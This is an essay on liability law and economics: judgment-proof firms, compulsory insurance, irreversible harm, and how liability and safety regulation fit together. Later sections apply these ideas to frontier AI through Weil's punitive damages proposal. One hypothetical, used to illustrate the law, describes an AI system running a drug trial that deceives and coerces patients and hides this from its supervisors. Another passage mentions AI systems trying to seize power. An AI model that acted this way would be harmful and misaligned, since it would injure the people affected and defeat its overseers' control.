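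Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to figures van ’t Veld and colleagues take from another study. Nearly all of that period came before the law, so the figures can't show how much of the increase liability caused.

Competition can also push firms to stay small. Suppose each plant in an industry is worth $10 million and has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does $100 million of harm. A company with one plant loses at most $10 million, so its expected liability is $100,000 a year. A company with 20 plants can pay for the whole accident, so its expected liability is $1 million a year per plant, and its prices have to cover the difference. Van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that if large firms have no advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability.

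Liability can favour large firms if they are safer. In this example the 20-plant company breaks even with its small rival if it cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1% per plant. van ’t Veld and colleagues show that liability always favours large firms if the accident rate per plant falls at least in proportion to the size of the firm, which here means to 0.05% or less. In that case liability also makes society better off, provided the industry stays competitive. If the condition fails, liability may do net harm by replacing large, efficient firms with small ones. The model leaves out insurance and the costs of bankruptcy, and both could change which firms survive.

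Monopoly does not solve the problem either. A monopolist is richer and so has more to lose, but van ’t Veld and colleagues find that a monopolist with enough at stake to take proper care must be charging too much.

### Why suits fail

Even a rich injurer has little to fear from liability if nobody sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's reasons why injurers may escape suit include untraceable causes, losses too small to sue over, court backlogs and legal time limits. Under the US law on toxic waste sites, for example, claimants must sue for damage to natural resources within three years of the discovery of the loss or the issue of the relevant regulations, whichever is later.

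Delay also affects whether the injurer can pay. A firm that was solvent when it buried its waste may have closed by the time anyone gets sick, and its owners may have spent the money. Most US states allow claims against the former shareholders of a dissolved company, but only for a short time.

### Class actions and probabilistic causation

A class action can solve the problem of losses too small to sue over individually, because ten million people who have each lost $50 can bring one $500 million claim. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) cites a survey which found that US victims receive only 42% of what defendants pay, and lawyers and others take the rest. This split doesn't weaken deterrence, because the firm pays the whole amount whoever receives it.

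A class action deters less if it settles for too little, and clients with $50 at stake have little reason to check whether the lawyer got a good deal. A class action also doesn't prove who caused the harm.

William Landes and Richard Posner studied accidents with many victims in *Tort Law as a Regulatory Regime for Catastrophic Personal Injuries* (1984). Courts have difficulty when the injury is a disease that people also get for other reasons. Suppose a town would normally have 100 cancer cases, and a factory's emissions raise the number to 130. Nobody can tell which 30 cases the factory caused. The chance that it caused any particular case is 23%, so under the usual 50% threshold every patient loses and the factory pays nothing. If the emissions had caused 150 extra cases, the chance would be 60%, and the factory would have to pay for all 250 cases, including the 100 it didn't cause. Liability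 therefore gives the factory little reason to reduce its emissions until they come close to doubling the number of cases.

Under probabilistic causation, a patient does not have to meet the threshold and instead recovers a share of his loss equal to the probability that the factory caused it. Each of the 130 patients recovers 23% of his loss, so the factory pays for 30 cases. David Rosenberg argued for this kind of proportional liability in 1984, for cases where causation is hard to establish. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list proportional liability among the causes of weak incentives, because the defendant pays only a fraction of the harm. In the factory's case the fractions add up to the full harm it caused, but only if every patient claims. If half of the patients sue, the factory pays for 15 cases and its incentive is half what it should be. A class action would solve this by including all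 130 patients.

Both remedies still have to wait until people get sick. Courts could instead let people sue when they are exposed, before the firm can disappear. If 10,000 people each face an extra 0.3% risk of a cancer that would cost them $1 million, each could claim $3,000, and the factory would pay $30 million, the cost of 30 cases. But the court would have to estimate the risk in advance, which gives up the main advantage Shavell claims for liability, that courts can measure harm after it happens. The 30 people who get cancer would have only $3,000 each, unless they had bought insurance.

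Class actions and probabilistic causation make an injurer more likely to be held liable, but they do not increase his ability to pay. They would help the victims of a large chemical company a lot but would do very little for those of a bankrupt dam owner.

### Minimum assets

The state can require people to have a minimum amount of assets before they carry on a dangerous activity. Shavell finds that this keeps out the people who would take the least care, and who would often carry on the activity when they shouldn't. It doesn't make those who qualify any more careful.

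A minimum asset requirement backfires when it excludes people who should be allowed to take part in the activity. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of harm, but accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would keep out an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant fairly carefully. The best requirement is always lower than the harm, because someone whose assets fall just short of the harm behaves almost as he should, and excluding him gains nothing.

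Shavell notes that a higher asset requirement does less damage if firms can raise more money from investors. But the state has to apply it early. Requiring proof of assets might have kept Boyce Hydro from taking over the Edenville licence, but it would have achieved little once the company already owned the dam and had no money.

### Compulsory insurance

Injurers with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would not have had to bear. Shavell shows that a person who doesn't mind risk will buy no insurance if his assets are less than the harm, and even someone who dislikes risk will buy none if his assets are low enough.

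Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 instead of $100, because his premium falls when he is more careful. When insurers can observe care in this way, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum-asset rule.

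Insurance also helps with large but very unlikely harms. Suppose the party with $80,000 that could do $10 million of harm had to insure for the full amount, and victims were certain to sue. It would spend the ideal $138.16 on care and pay a premium of $10. This result depends on the insurer knowing that the chance of an accident is one in a million.

Compulsory insurance can make injurers less careful when insurers can't observe how careful they are. An insurer can check that a nuclear plant has a certain safety device but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy may skip extra training and inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

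Paying for liability insurance makes a person less careful even when an accident would bankrupt him with or without it, because the premium leaves him with less to lose. In a numerical example from Shavell, with his units read as thousands of dollars, people could do $100,000 of harm, and spending $2,490 on care cuts the chance of it from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 and no insurance takes care, because it saves him an expected $2,500 (5% of $50,000). If he must have about $87,000 in assets and insurance combined, the premium leaves him with less than $46,340. Care then saves him less than $2,320, so he stops taking it. Requiring everyone to own $50,000 works better in this example, because it keeps people with $20,000, who wouldn't have taken care, out of the activity without weakening this man's incentive.

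Compulsory insurance can still be better than a minimum-asset rule when care makes little difference to the risk. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 in harm however careful people are, and is worth $15,000 to some people and $5,000 to others. The expected harm is $10,000, so only the first group should take part. An asset rule has to require $50,000 to discourage the second group, which also excludes people in the first group who own less than that. Compulsory insurance for the full harm would cost each participant $10,000, so only the first group would take part.

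Some people can't afford the premium for full liability insurance even though the activity is worth more to them than the harm it would do. Driving is an example, since much of its value to the driver isn't financial. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which may be able to borrow against future profits. He therefore favours compulsory insurance for the full harm if firms can borrow, the victims are not their customers and insurers can observe care. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, a dangerous firm already loses money because it has to charge less.

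### Lenders and parent companies

The law can also make someone else pay, such as a bank that lent the firm money or a company that owns it. This puts more assets at risk. It also makes the firm more careful if the lender or parent company can see what the firm is doing, because they will insist on safety as a condition of funding.

A lender that is liable for harm a firm causes, but can't see how much care the firm takes, will charge higher interest to cover its risk. Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that the extra interest leaves the firm with less to lose and so less reason to take care. Lenders may also ask owners to put in more of their own money, which gives the firm more reason to take care. Pitchford concludes that lenders should generally be liable for only part of the harm. James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman add that lenders and parent companies may shrink their assets to avoid liability,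 which can make their businesses less efficient.

Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. At Edenville, the state won its $119.8 million judgment against Lee Mueller personally, and he filed for bankruptcy. Criminal penalties could still deter an owner like him, because people fear prison regardless of their wealth. Shavell notes, however, that imprisonment is costly for society.

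## Harm that is irreversible or has no precedent

Asset requirements and compulsory insurance address a shortage of money, so they help less when a loss is irreversible. Shavell counts a death as a large value of h, but an irreversible loss differs from an equally large recoverable one in three ways: money can't restore what people had, there may be no court or plaintiff left, and nobody can learn from the first case.

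### What finality adds to size

Damages can pay to rebuild a flooded house, but they cannot bring back the people killed at Bhopal. This limit applies even to a single death, but not to a reversible loss, however large. It weakens compensation more than deterrence, because an injurer who must pay the full value of a life still has a good reason to protect it.

In almost every US state, damages for a death leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The estate can sue for harm the victim suffered before death, such as hospital bills and lost wages, and relatives can sue for their own losses. If courts applied these rules literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, since nobody would suffer beforehand and no relatives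 would survive. Weil doesn't expect courts to go that far, but he wants states to change their laws on damages for death.

Only the most extreme disasters leave no court or plaintiff. Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody could collect damages for it. He includes extinction, a disaster that stops the legal system from working, and a loss too big for the firm and its insurers to pay. A large reversible loss can belong to the last group and raise the insolvency problem, but victims can still sue, and the judgment may deter other firms. If the disaster destroys the courts, even an injurer with unlimited wealth has nothing to fear from liability. Weil grants that a company that destroys the world also destroys itself, but its own loss is far smaller than the deaths of eight billion people.

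People can also learn from a large reversible loss. When a dam fails, engineers look for the cause and other owners can inspect their own dams. Shavell's main argument for liability, that a court can measure harm after it happens, assumes that a court will still exist to measure it. A harm with no precedent poses part of the same problem even if it is reversible, because there is no accident rate from which to estimate p(x). People can correct a bad estimate after the first case if the harm is reversible, but not if it is final.

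### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision needs a stricter test than a reversible one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop or preserve a wild area. They found that people who treat the average outcome as certain will make irreversible choices too often, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

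Suppose a company has bred a fast-growing fish and wants to release it into a river. The fish would bring in $30 million a year. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it would do $200 million of damage a year. Only the next two years count, and nobody can remove the fish once it is in the river.

Releasing the fish now brings in $60 million and carries an expected harm of $40 million (a 10% chance of $400 million), so the expected gain is $20 million. But suppose a study during the first year would show whether the fish is harmful. If the company waits for the result, it gives up the first year's income and releases the fish only if it is safe. The expected gain is then 90% of $30 million, or $27 million, so waiting is better.

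| Expected gain | Release now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can remove the fish | $20 million | $27 million |
| The company can remove the fish after a year | $37 million | $27 million |

If the company could remove the fish, it should release the fish at once. It would expect to gain $10 million in the first year, find out whether the fish was harmful, and keep it in the river only if it was safe, for another $27 million. The yearly harm is the same in both rows.

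Waiting without a study would be worth only $10 million, the expected gain from having the fish in the river for the second year. The study therefore adds $17 million for a company that has kept its options open. Arrow and Fisher called this added value quasi-option value. If the study might be inconclusive, waiting is better only if the chance of an answer is above 59%. Delay has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything from it. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when patients die while regulators study a new medicine.

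None of this favours regulation if liability works perfectly, because a company that must pay for all the harm faces the figures in the table and waits. A company with only $50 million to lose expects to gain $55 million by releasing the fish now and $27 million by waiting, so it releases the fish now. A negligence rule may also fail if the court asks whether the company released the fish carefully but not whether it should have waited.

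### Posner on extreme risks

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid strikes, bioterrorism, climate change and dangerous experiments in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). One of his cases was a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had judged it extremely unlikely that its collisions would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Posner deliberately set the cost of human extinction low, at $600 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in ten million a year, the expected harm is $60 million a year, which is enough to matter when the value of the research is hard to estimate.

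The result depends heavily on the value of a life. $600 trillion is $100,000 for each of the six billion people alive at the time. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, and at that value the same risk would cost $6 billion a year. Posner chose a lower figure partly because studies of how much people pay to avoid ordinary risks are a poor guide to extremely small ones.

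He also suggested a way to reason without knowing the probability of disaster. If $6 million a year is the right amount for a government to spend to prevent a $600 trillion loss, the implied chance of disaster is about one in 100 million a year. Scientists can then say whether the real chance seems higher. This comparison can show that the spending is badly wrong, though it doesn't produce an estimate of the risk. A government can also look for precautions that are clearly worth their cost over a wide range of possible risks.

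Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and could forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. This is the strongest form of ex ante regulation, and it suits a danger that courts could never deal with afterwards. But the board would have to rely on physicists to assess the risk, and many of them would want the projects to go ahead.

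### Harm that money only partly repairs

Many irreversible harms leave survivors who can sue, but damages cover only part of what they lost. In *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (2014), Massimo D'Antoni and Avraham Tabbach show that when victims can also take precautions and do not expect full compensation, the same liability rule can lead to more than one stable outcome.

In a hypothetical example, a factory accident would do $100 million of harm to a village, and a court would award half of that. The factory can take precautions for $1 million, or the villagers can build shelters for $2.9 million. The chance of this harm is 10% if neither acts, 4% if only one does, and 3% if both do.

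If the villagers do nothing, precautions save the factory $3 million in expected damages, so the factory takes them. The villagers then have little reason to build shelters. But if the villagers have already built shelters, precautions save the factory only $500,000, so it takes none. The villagers are right to keep the shelters, because their uncompensated loss would rise by $3 million without them. Either outcome can last, at a total cost of $5 million if the factory takes precautions and $6.9 million if the villagers build shelters.

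With full compensation, the villagers would have no financial reason to build shelters, and the factory would take the precautions. A safety rule requiring those precautions also leads to the cheaper outcome. So regulation can help even when the injurer is rich and certain to face a suit. People can't build shelters against every catastrophe, though, so this argument applies mainly to local harms such as explosions and floods.

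### Weil's proposal

Most writers on the subject conclude that the biggest harms need regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply this view to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They see safety rules as the obvious remedy for harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that courts can charge a company for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

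Weil proposes that a company pay punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, in a smaller case that could easily have gone much worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Honest recruitment fails, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. The system's failure is limited, but the people who deployed it could not have been sure that it would be.

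Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million. A legislature could send part of this money to an AI safety fund, as Weil (2024) suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The deterrent would be the same, because the company would pay the same amount.

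Some accidents say more than others about the danger of a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP is an elasticity that measures how far the uninsurable risk would fall if the company took precautions against this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harm.

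To see how the elasticities matter, suppose the system deceived only 50 of the 100 patients and the other 50 fell ill because of a simple dosing error. The elasticity is 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the average is 0.6. Each patient suffered 1% of the total harm, and N is still $2 billion.

| | Elasticity | Punitive damages for each patient | Total for 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
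| Deceived by the system | 1 | $33.3 million | $1.67 billion |
| Given the wrong dose | 0.2 | $6.7 million | $0.33 billion |

The company pays $2 billion in both versions of the example, but most of it now goes to the patients whose injuries are closely linked to the larger danger. The company therefore has more reason to prevent deception than to prevent dosing errors.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

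Weil's plan also makes developers strictly liable. Under negligence, the patients would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, which is hard when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), current law does not count refraining from building or deploying the system as such a precaution. He wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting.

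Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), disputes this account of negligence. He argues that a court can find a company negligent for releasing a system at all if the remaining risk is unreasonable. He also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders. A developer that must pay for every misuse of some computer code may stop its system from writing that code, even if most users would do something useful with it. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change the company's reason to block that particular use, and that a subsidy precise enough to change it would be very hard to run.

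The last part of the plan is compulsory insurance. Cover would rise with the system's dangerous abilities, and a company that could neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital could not deploy the system. Weil told Filan that a regulator could set the amount according to the worst harm it thought the system could do. He understood that policies then reached about $10 billion at most, although his paper had assumed that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion. A court would start with a low insurance limit and raise it for a company that could prove it had more cover. Ordinary damages would apply to possible harms below the limit, and the punitive calculation to those above it.

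Weil admits that the punitive part would need a big change in US law. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, are reluctant to award many times the compensation (his example has 200 times), and have no precedent for charging a defendant for harm that never happened. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for cases in which an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not follow them. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, although he notes that legislatures usually make suing harder. A law could also announce the rule before any accident, which matters because companies respond to the damages they expect.

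### Estimating a disaster that never happened

A jury applying the formula has to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts test the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it, and another would estimate the chance that the system would take it if it could. If those chances are 10% and 2%, and the harm would be $1 trillion, the route adds $2 billion to N. The sum over the tested routes is a lower bound on N, because the experts may have missed some routes.

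They have to estimate the risk as it should have looked to the company when it trained or deployed the system. The accident can help them decide which routes to examine, but it should not by itself change their estimate, since the company didn't know then that it would happen.

N varies widely with the value placed on human extinction. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, N is $600 million at Posner's value of $600 trillion, and $80 billion if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million. Expert disagreement about the probability will widen the range further.

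Weil replies that regulators need the same estimates, at least implicitly, to decide how strict their rules should be, and that they have to make them earlier, before they have seen how the system fails. In the interview he adds that regulators need to know which precautions work, while a jury can leave that to the company. This is a good answer to someone who wants a regulator to decide exactly how much risk to allow, but it is weaker against simple safety rules. A $1 million test that would remove the danger of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth requiring whether the danger is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The regulator doesn't have to choose between those figures, but a jury does, because its award would be 100 times larger for the first than for the second.

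Weil also argues that errors by individual juries don't matter if they aren't biased in one direction, because the company cares about the average award. That doesn't hold if the company can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but half of juries would award $1 billion and half $3 billion. A company with $2 billion would pay only $1.5 billion on average.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. It would multiply damages according to how many dangerous features on a checklist applied to the case. Weil objects that the weights are arbitrary and that many features are matters of degree. He would accept a fixed formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well and used figures juries could easily estimate.

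### When no small accident comes first

Weil's scheme depends on accidents small enough for a court to handle, because a company whose first accident is a catastrophe never pays. Filan worries about systems so capable that they either behave well or do terrible things without anyone catching them in time. Weil replies that a dangerous system may have narrow goals, like the one in the drug trial, or may try to seize power and fail. He adds that the scheme can work with few such cases, or even none, as long as companies think one is likely.

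How likely the warning accident has to be depends on how the court measures CT, the compensable harm. In the formula, CT is the harm expected in advance, but Weil writes that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. Suppose the accident that injures the 100 patients has only a 5% chance of happening. If the court uses the actual harm of $10 million, the company pays $2 billion when the accident happens, so its expected payment is $100 million, a twentieth of the right amount. If the court uses the expected harm of $500,000, the company owes $40 billion when the accident happens. Its expected payment is then the right amount, $2 billion, but only if it can pay the full $40 billion. When warning accidents are rare, the company may therefore be unable to pay the damages, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

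In a reply to a reader, Weil accepts that the scheme would not work well if AI company leaders expect warnings to be rare. He hopes that compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer may be more cautious than a developer who underrates the danger. Insurance would help if the developer is wrong about how rare warnings are, but if the developer is right, the insurer will also expect few claims and charge a low premium. The insurer also has no reason to charge for the risk of a catastrophe if it doesn't expect to pay after one.

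### Fewer warnings without less danger

A company could also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil designed the formula partly to stop this. If the company cuts the number of injured patients from 100 to 10, compensation falls from $10 million to $1 million, but punitive damages stay at $2 billion, now shared among ten people. The company lowers its punitive damages only if it reduces N or prevents every injury that could lead to a suit.

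Preventing every injury may be easier. If the company cuts the chance of any accident from 50% to 5%, and the court uses actual harm for CT, the company's expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $100 million, even if the danger of catastrophe has not changed. Weil calls this a real concern and says courts should give heavy weight to the elasticities. But the elasticities only affect the size of an award after an accident, so they have no effect when the company prevents the accident. They would discourage this strategy only if preventing the small accidents also tended to prevent the large one.

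Ramakrishnan argues that any form of liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose harm that could lead to a suit. He considers this especially serious for AI, because society relies on developers to discover what could go wrong. Under Weil's scheme, a test that revealed a catastrophic risk could add billions to a later award. A company that ran no tests might still have to pay, since Weil counts what it should have known as well as what it knew, but a jury will find it harder to determine what the tests would have shown.

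Ramakrishnan also applies the insolvency problem to AI. In his example, a strictly liable developer with less than $1 trillion can release a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Since either accident would bankrupt it, the developer chooses the more profitable release. Weil's punitive damages would restore some of the difference in liability, because the award after a small accident would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. However, a company facing an award it can't pay may take more risks in the hope of earning its way out, which Ramakrishnan calls gambling for resurrection.

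Legislatures could reduce these problems by imposing extra damages on companies that failed to investigate, disclose harm or hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. Weil would also regulate directly in some cases. He gives the example of a company that publishes a model rivals can learn from, which pushes another developer to rush out something dangerous. Nobody injured by the second developer's system could plausibly win a suit against the first.

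## What regulators know, and why both instruments are used together

Ramakrishnan's remedy depends on officials or independent experts who can tell whether a developer has dealt with its risks. Critics of advance rules doubt that government has enough people who can do this.

### The case against rules in advance

Weil argues that the labs that train the most advanced AI models understand them much better than an agency could. A regulator also has to estimate each rule's compliance costs and how much useful work it would prevent, so he expects even a very able agency to make some rules too strict and others too lax. He grants that a few rules are clearly worth having but thinks companies that faced full liability would do what those rules require anyway.

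Rules also become outdated, so a regulator has to keep updating them before anything goes wrong, while a court can look at the facts of each case afterwards. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who prefer regulation overall, count this as an advantage of tort law in a fast-moving field. But a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle, so judges get few chances to develop the law.

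Regulators can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they oversee. Companies can lobby one central agency more easily than courts in 50 states. But they can also lobby legislatures to change tort law, and US industries have done so for decades. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, mention an argument that liability is more vulnerable, because a firm has more reason to bribe or pressure officials when the payment at stake is very large.

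Strict rules can also stop useful activity. Weil says that US nuclear power rules strengthened after 1974 almost entirely stifled development of an energy source much safer than coal or gas. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that heavy mandates could make language models too cautious to discuss sensitive subjects, and therefore worse for teaching and research. They say the same of unclear liability rules, so their warning is not a reason to prefer courts to agencies.

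The most important objection to safety rules for AI is that they are good at spreading practices that already work but bad at producing new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so Weil thinks no regulator could write the right rules, short of banning the most capable models. Making a company pay for whatever goes wrong gives it a reason to look for better precautions, which rules alone do not.

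### How wrong can a regulator be?

We can measure the knowledge objection using the earlier example of a firm that owns $80,000, could do $10 million of harm and has a 90% chance of being sued. Suppose every firm is like this one, and a regulator sets a standard that would be ideal if the regulator's estimate of the harm were right. The figures extend Shavell's example and are not his.

| What determines the firm's care | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost |
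|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | $138 | $10 | $148 |
| Rule, with harm overestimated tenfold | $161 | $1 | $162 |
| Rule, with harm underestimated tenfold | $115 | $100 | $215 |
| Rule, with harm underestimated a hundredfold | $92 | $1,000 | $1,092 |
| Liability alone | $89 | $1,389 | $1,478 |

A regulator who estimates a $10 million harm at $1 million still does far better than liability. The firm knows the true figure but has no reason to act on it, because it can lose only $80,000. Since it has a 90% chance of losing that amount, it acts as if the harm were $72,000. The regulator does worse than liability only if its own estimate is below $72,000, which would be more than 138 times too low.

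The result depends on the formula for the chance of an accident, p(x) = e^(−0.1x), under which extra care is very effective and an overly strict standard adds little cost. If the chance were 1/(1+x), the lowest possible cost would be about $6,300, and liability would cost about $37,500. A tenfold error by the regulator in either direction would cost about $11,000. Regulation would still cost less than liability unless the regulator's estimate was wrong by a factor of 139 or more, but overestimates would cost as much as underestimates.

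That result also depends on the firms being identical. If only one firm in 100 could do $10 million of harm and the other 99 could do $10,000 each, the best uniform rule would cost an average of $103 per firm, compared with $93 for liability alone. If the regulator could identify the dangerous firm and left the rest to the courts, the average would fall to about $80, within a dollar of the lowest possible cost, even if the regulator underestimated that firm's harm tenfold. In this example, identifying the dangerous firm saves more than estimating its harm accurately.

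Finally, the table assumes that every firm obeys the rule. A firm that ignored it and did not fear a lawsuit would spend nothing on care and would certainly have an accident. One such firm in about 8,000 would cancel the advantage of the rule that underestimates harm tenfold. With liability behind the rule, a firm that ignored it would still spend $89 on care, which is a practical reason to keep both.

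### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell argues for using both instruments because some injurers can't pay for the harm they cause or don't get sued. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason that applies even to a rich firm that is certain to be sued. Under negligence, a firm has to guess how much care a court will later require, which is easy for a driver but hard for a company with a new technology. The working-paper version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives genetic engineering as an example.

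The firm's expected cost is

x + A(x)R(x)

where A(x) is the expected harm at care x, and R(x) is the chance that the court finds x too low. Extra care makes accidents rarer, but the firm counts only part of that benefit, because it pays for accidents only when it loses in court. This leads it to take too little care. Extra care also makes it less likely to lose, which can lead it to take too much. Great uncertainty about the standard weakens the second effect, so the firm takes too little care. With slight uncertainty it takes too much, since a few extra dollars buy near-certain safety from a judgment.

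Shavell's accident formula can illustrate this. Under the formula, a firm that could do $100,000 of harm ought to spend $92.10 on care. If the firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $5 of that amount, it spends $94.45, but if the range is $20 either way, it spends $89.93.

A safety rule helps in the second case because the firm knows no court will demand less than the rule requires, so it expects a higher standard. The best rule in this example is $82.10, which leads the firm to spend the ideal $92.10. A rule set at $92.10 would push its spending to about $95.10. In the first case the firm is already too careful, and a rule can only make that worse. Kolstad and colleagues therefore recommend using both instruments only where uncertainty or costly precautions would otherwise leave care too low, or where firms expect courts to be much too lenient. The rule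 should then be below the ideal level of care.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out a gap in the proof. Kolstad and colleagues multiplied the firm's chance of losing by the average harm over all cases. The average award in cases the firm loses may differ from that average, because a court that thinks an accident was very costly may both demand more care and award more money. Ewerhart and Schmitz complete the argument by assuming that damages equal the harm people expected beforehand and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the court's view. Both conditions hold in the example above.

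Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, makes the more basic objection that this model doesn't explain why anyone would want liability at all. The regulator in the model knows the ideal level of care and can enforce it perfectly, so it could require $92.10 and abolish lawsuits. The model is still useful to a regulator whose country already has negligence law and isn't going to repeal it.

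### Rich firms and poor firms

Schmitz also thinks that Shavell's argument for joint use depends on courts mistakenly failing to raise damages to make up for injurers who escape suit. In Shavell's example with $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, dividing damages by 0.65 would cut the average cost under liability alone from $96.17 to $95.56, below the cost of regulation alone ($96.12) or the combination that Shavell recommended ($96.04).

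Schmitz proves that when every firm has the same wealth, combining a rule with corrected damages is never better than using one of them alone. A low rule affects only firms that could do little harm, and those firms already take ideal care. A high rule binds every firm, so liability has no further effect. Regulation is better if firms' wealth is below some threshold, and liability is better if it is above.

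Using both instruments becomes worthwhile again when some firms are poor and others rich. A rule keeps poor firms from taking almost no care, and lawsuits lead rich firms to do more than the rule requires if they could do a lot of harm. Schmitz shows that this beats either instrument alone if poor firms are below the threshold, rich firms are well above it and enough of the firms are poor. The best rule is less strict than it would be without liability, because the rich firms don't need a rule. In theory the state could apply the rule only to poor firms and never need both instruments for the same firm, but Schmitz notes that people might object to different rules for rich and poor.

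Schmitz finds it unsatisfactory to base a theory on courts repeatedly making the same error. But US courts do make this error, since they seldom raise damages to account for injurers who escape liability. Shavell's assumption describes the law fairly well, though not what the law could be. Schmitz's own argument doesn't depend on courts making this error, so it is a stronger reason to use regulation and liability together.

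### Lenient rules and strict courts

Most US courts treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself, but obeying the rule doesn't prove that a firm was careful enough. If a rule requires 40 units of care, a firm that takes 39 is negligent, and a firm that takes 40 may be too if a court decides it should have taken 50. Most European legal systems are similar. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci 2007) explains why this combination makes sense.

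Under negligence, a firm with limited assets may gain from being very careless but not from being slightly careless. Suppose a firm with $30,000 could do $100,000 of harm and is certain to be sued if it does. In Shavell's formula, due care costs $92.10, and a firm that takes it owes no damages. The firm's cheapest careless option is to spend $80.06 on care and expect to pay $10 in damages. That totals $90.06, so it chooses to be careless.

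Suppose a regulator requires every firm to spend at least $88. A firm that spends only $88 and risks a judgment faces a total cost of $92.52, so it prefers to spend $92.10 and avoid liability. The rule is about $4 too low, but combined with liability it produces ideal care. Any rule from $87.21 up to the ideal would do the same, so the regulator doesn't need to know the exact ideal. It can also set lower fines than it would need without liability, because a firm that breaks the rule faces damages too.

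For catastrophic harm this leeway almost disappears. If the firm owns $80,000 and could do $10 million of harm, the rule has to be within about 8 cents of the ideal $138.16. If the rule is set lower than that, the firm does only what the rule requires and accepts the small risk of losing its $80,000. The result also fails if a careless firm doesn't have to pay for accidents that would have happened anyway. In that case the firm with $30,000 spends only $88.

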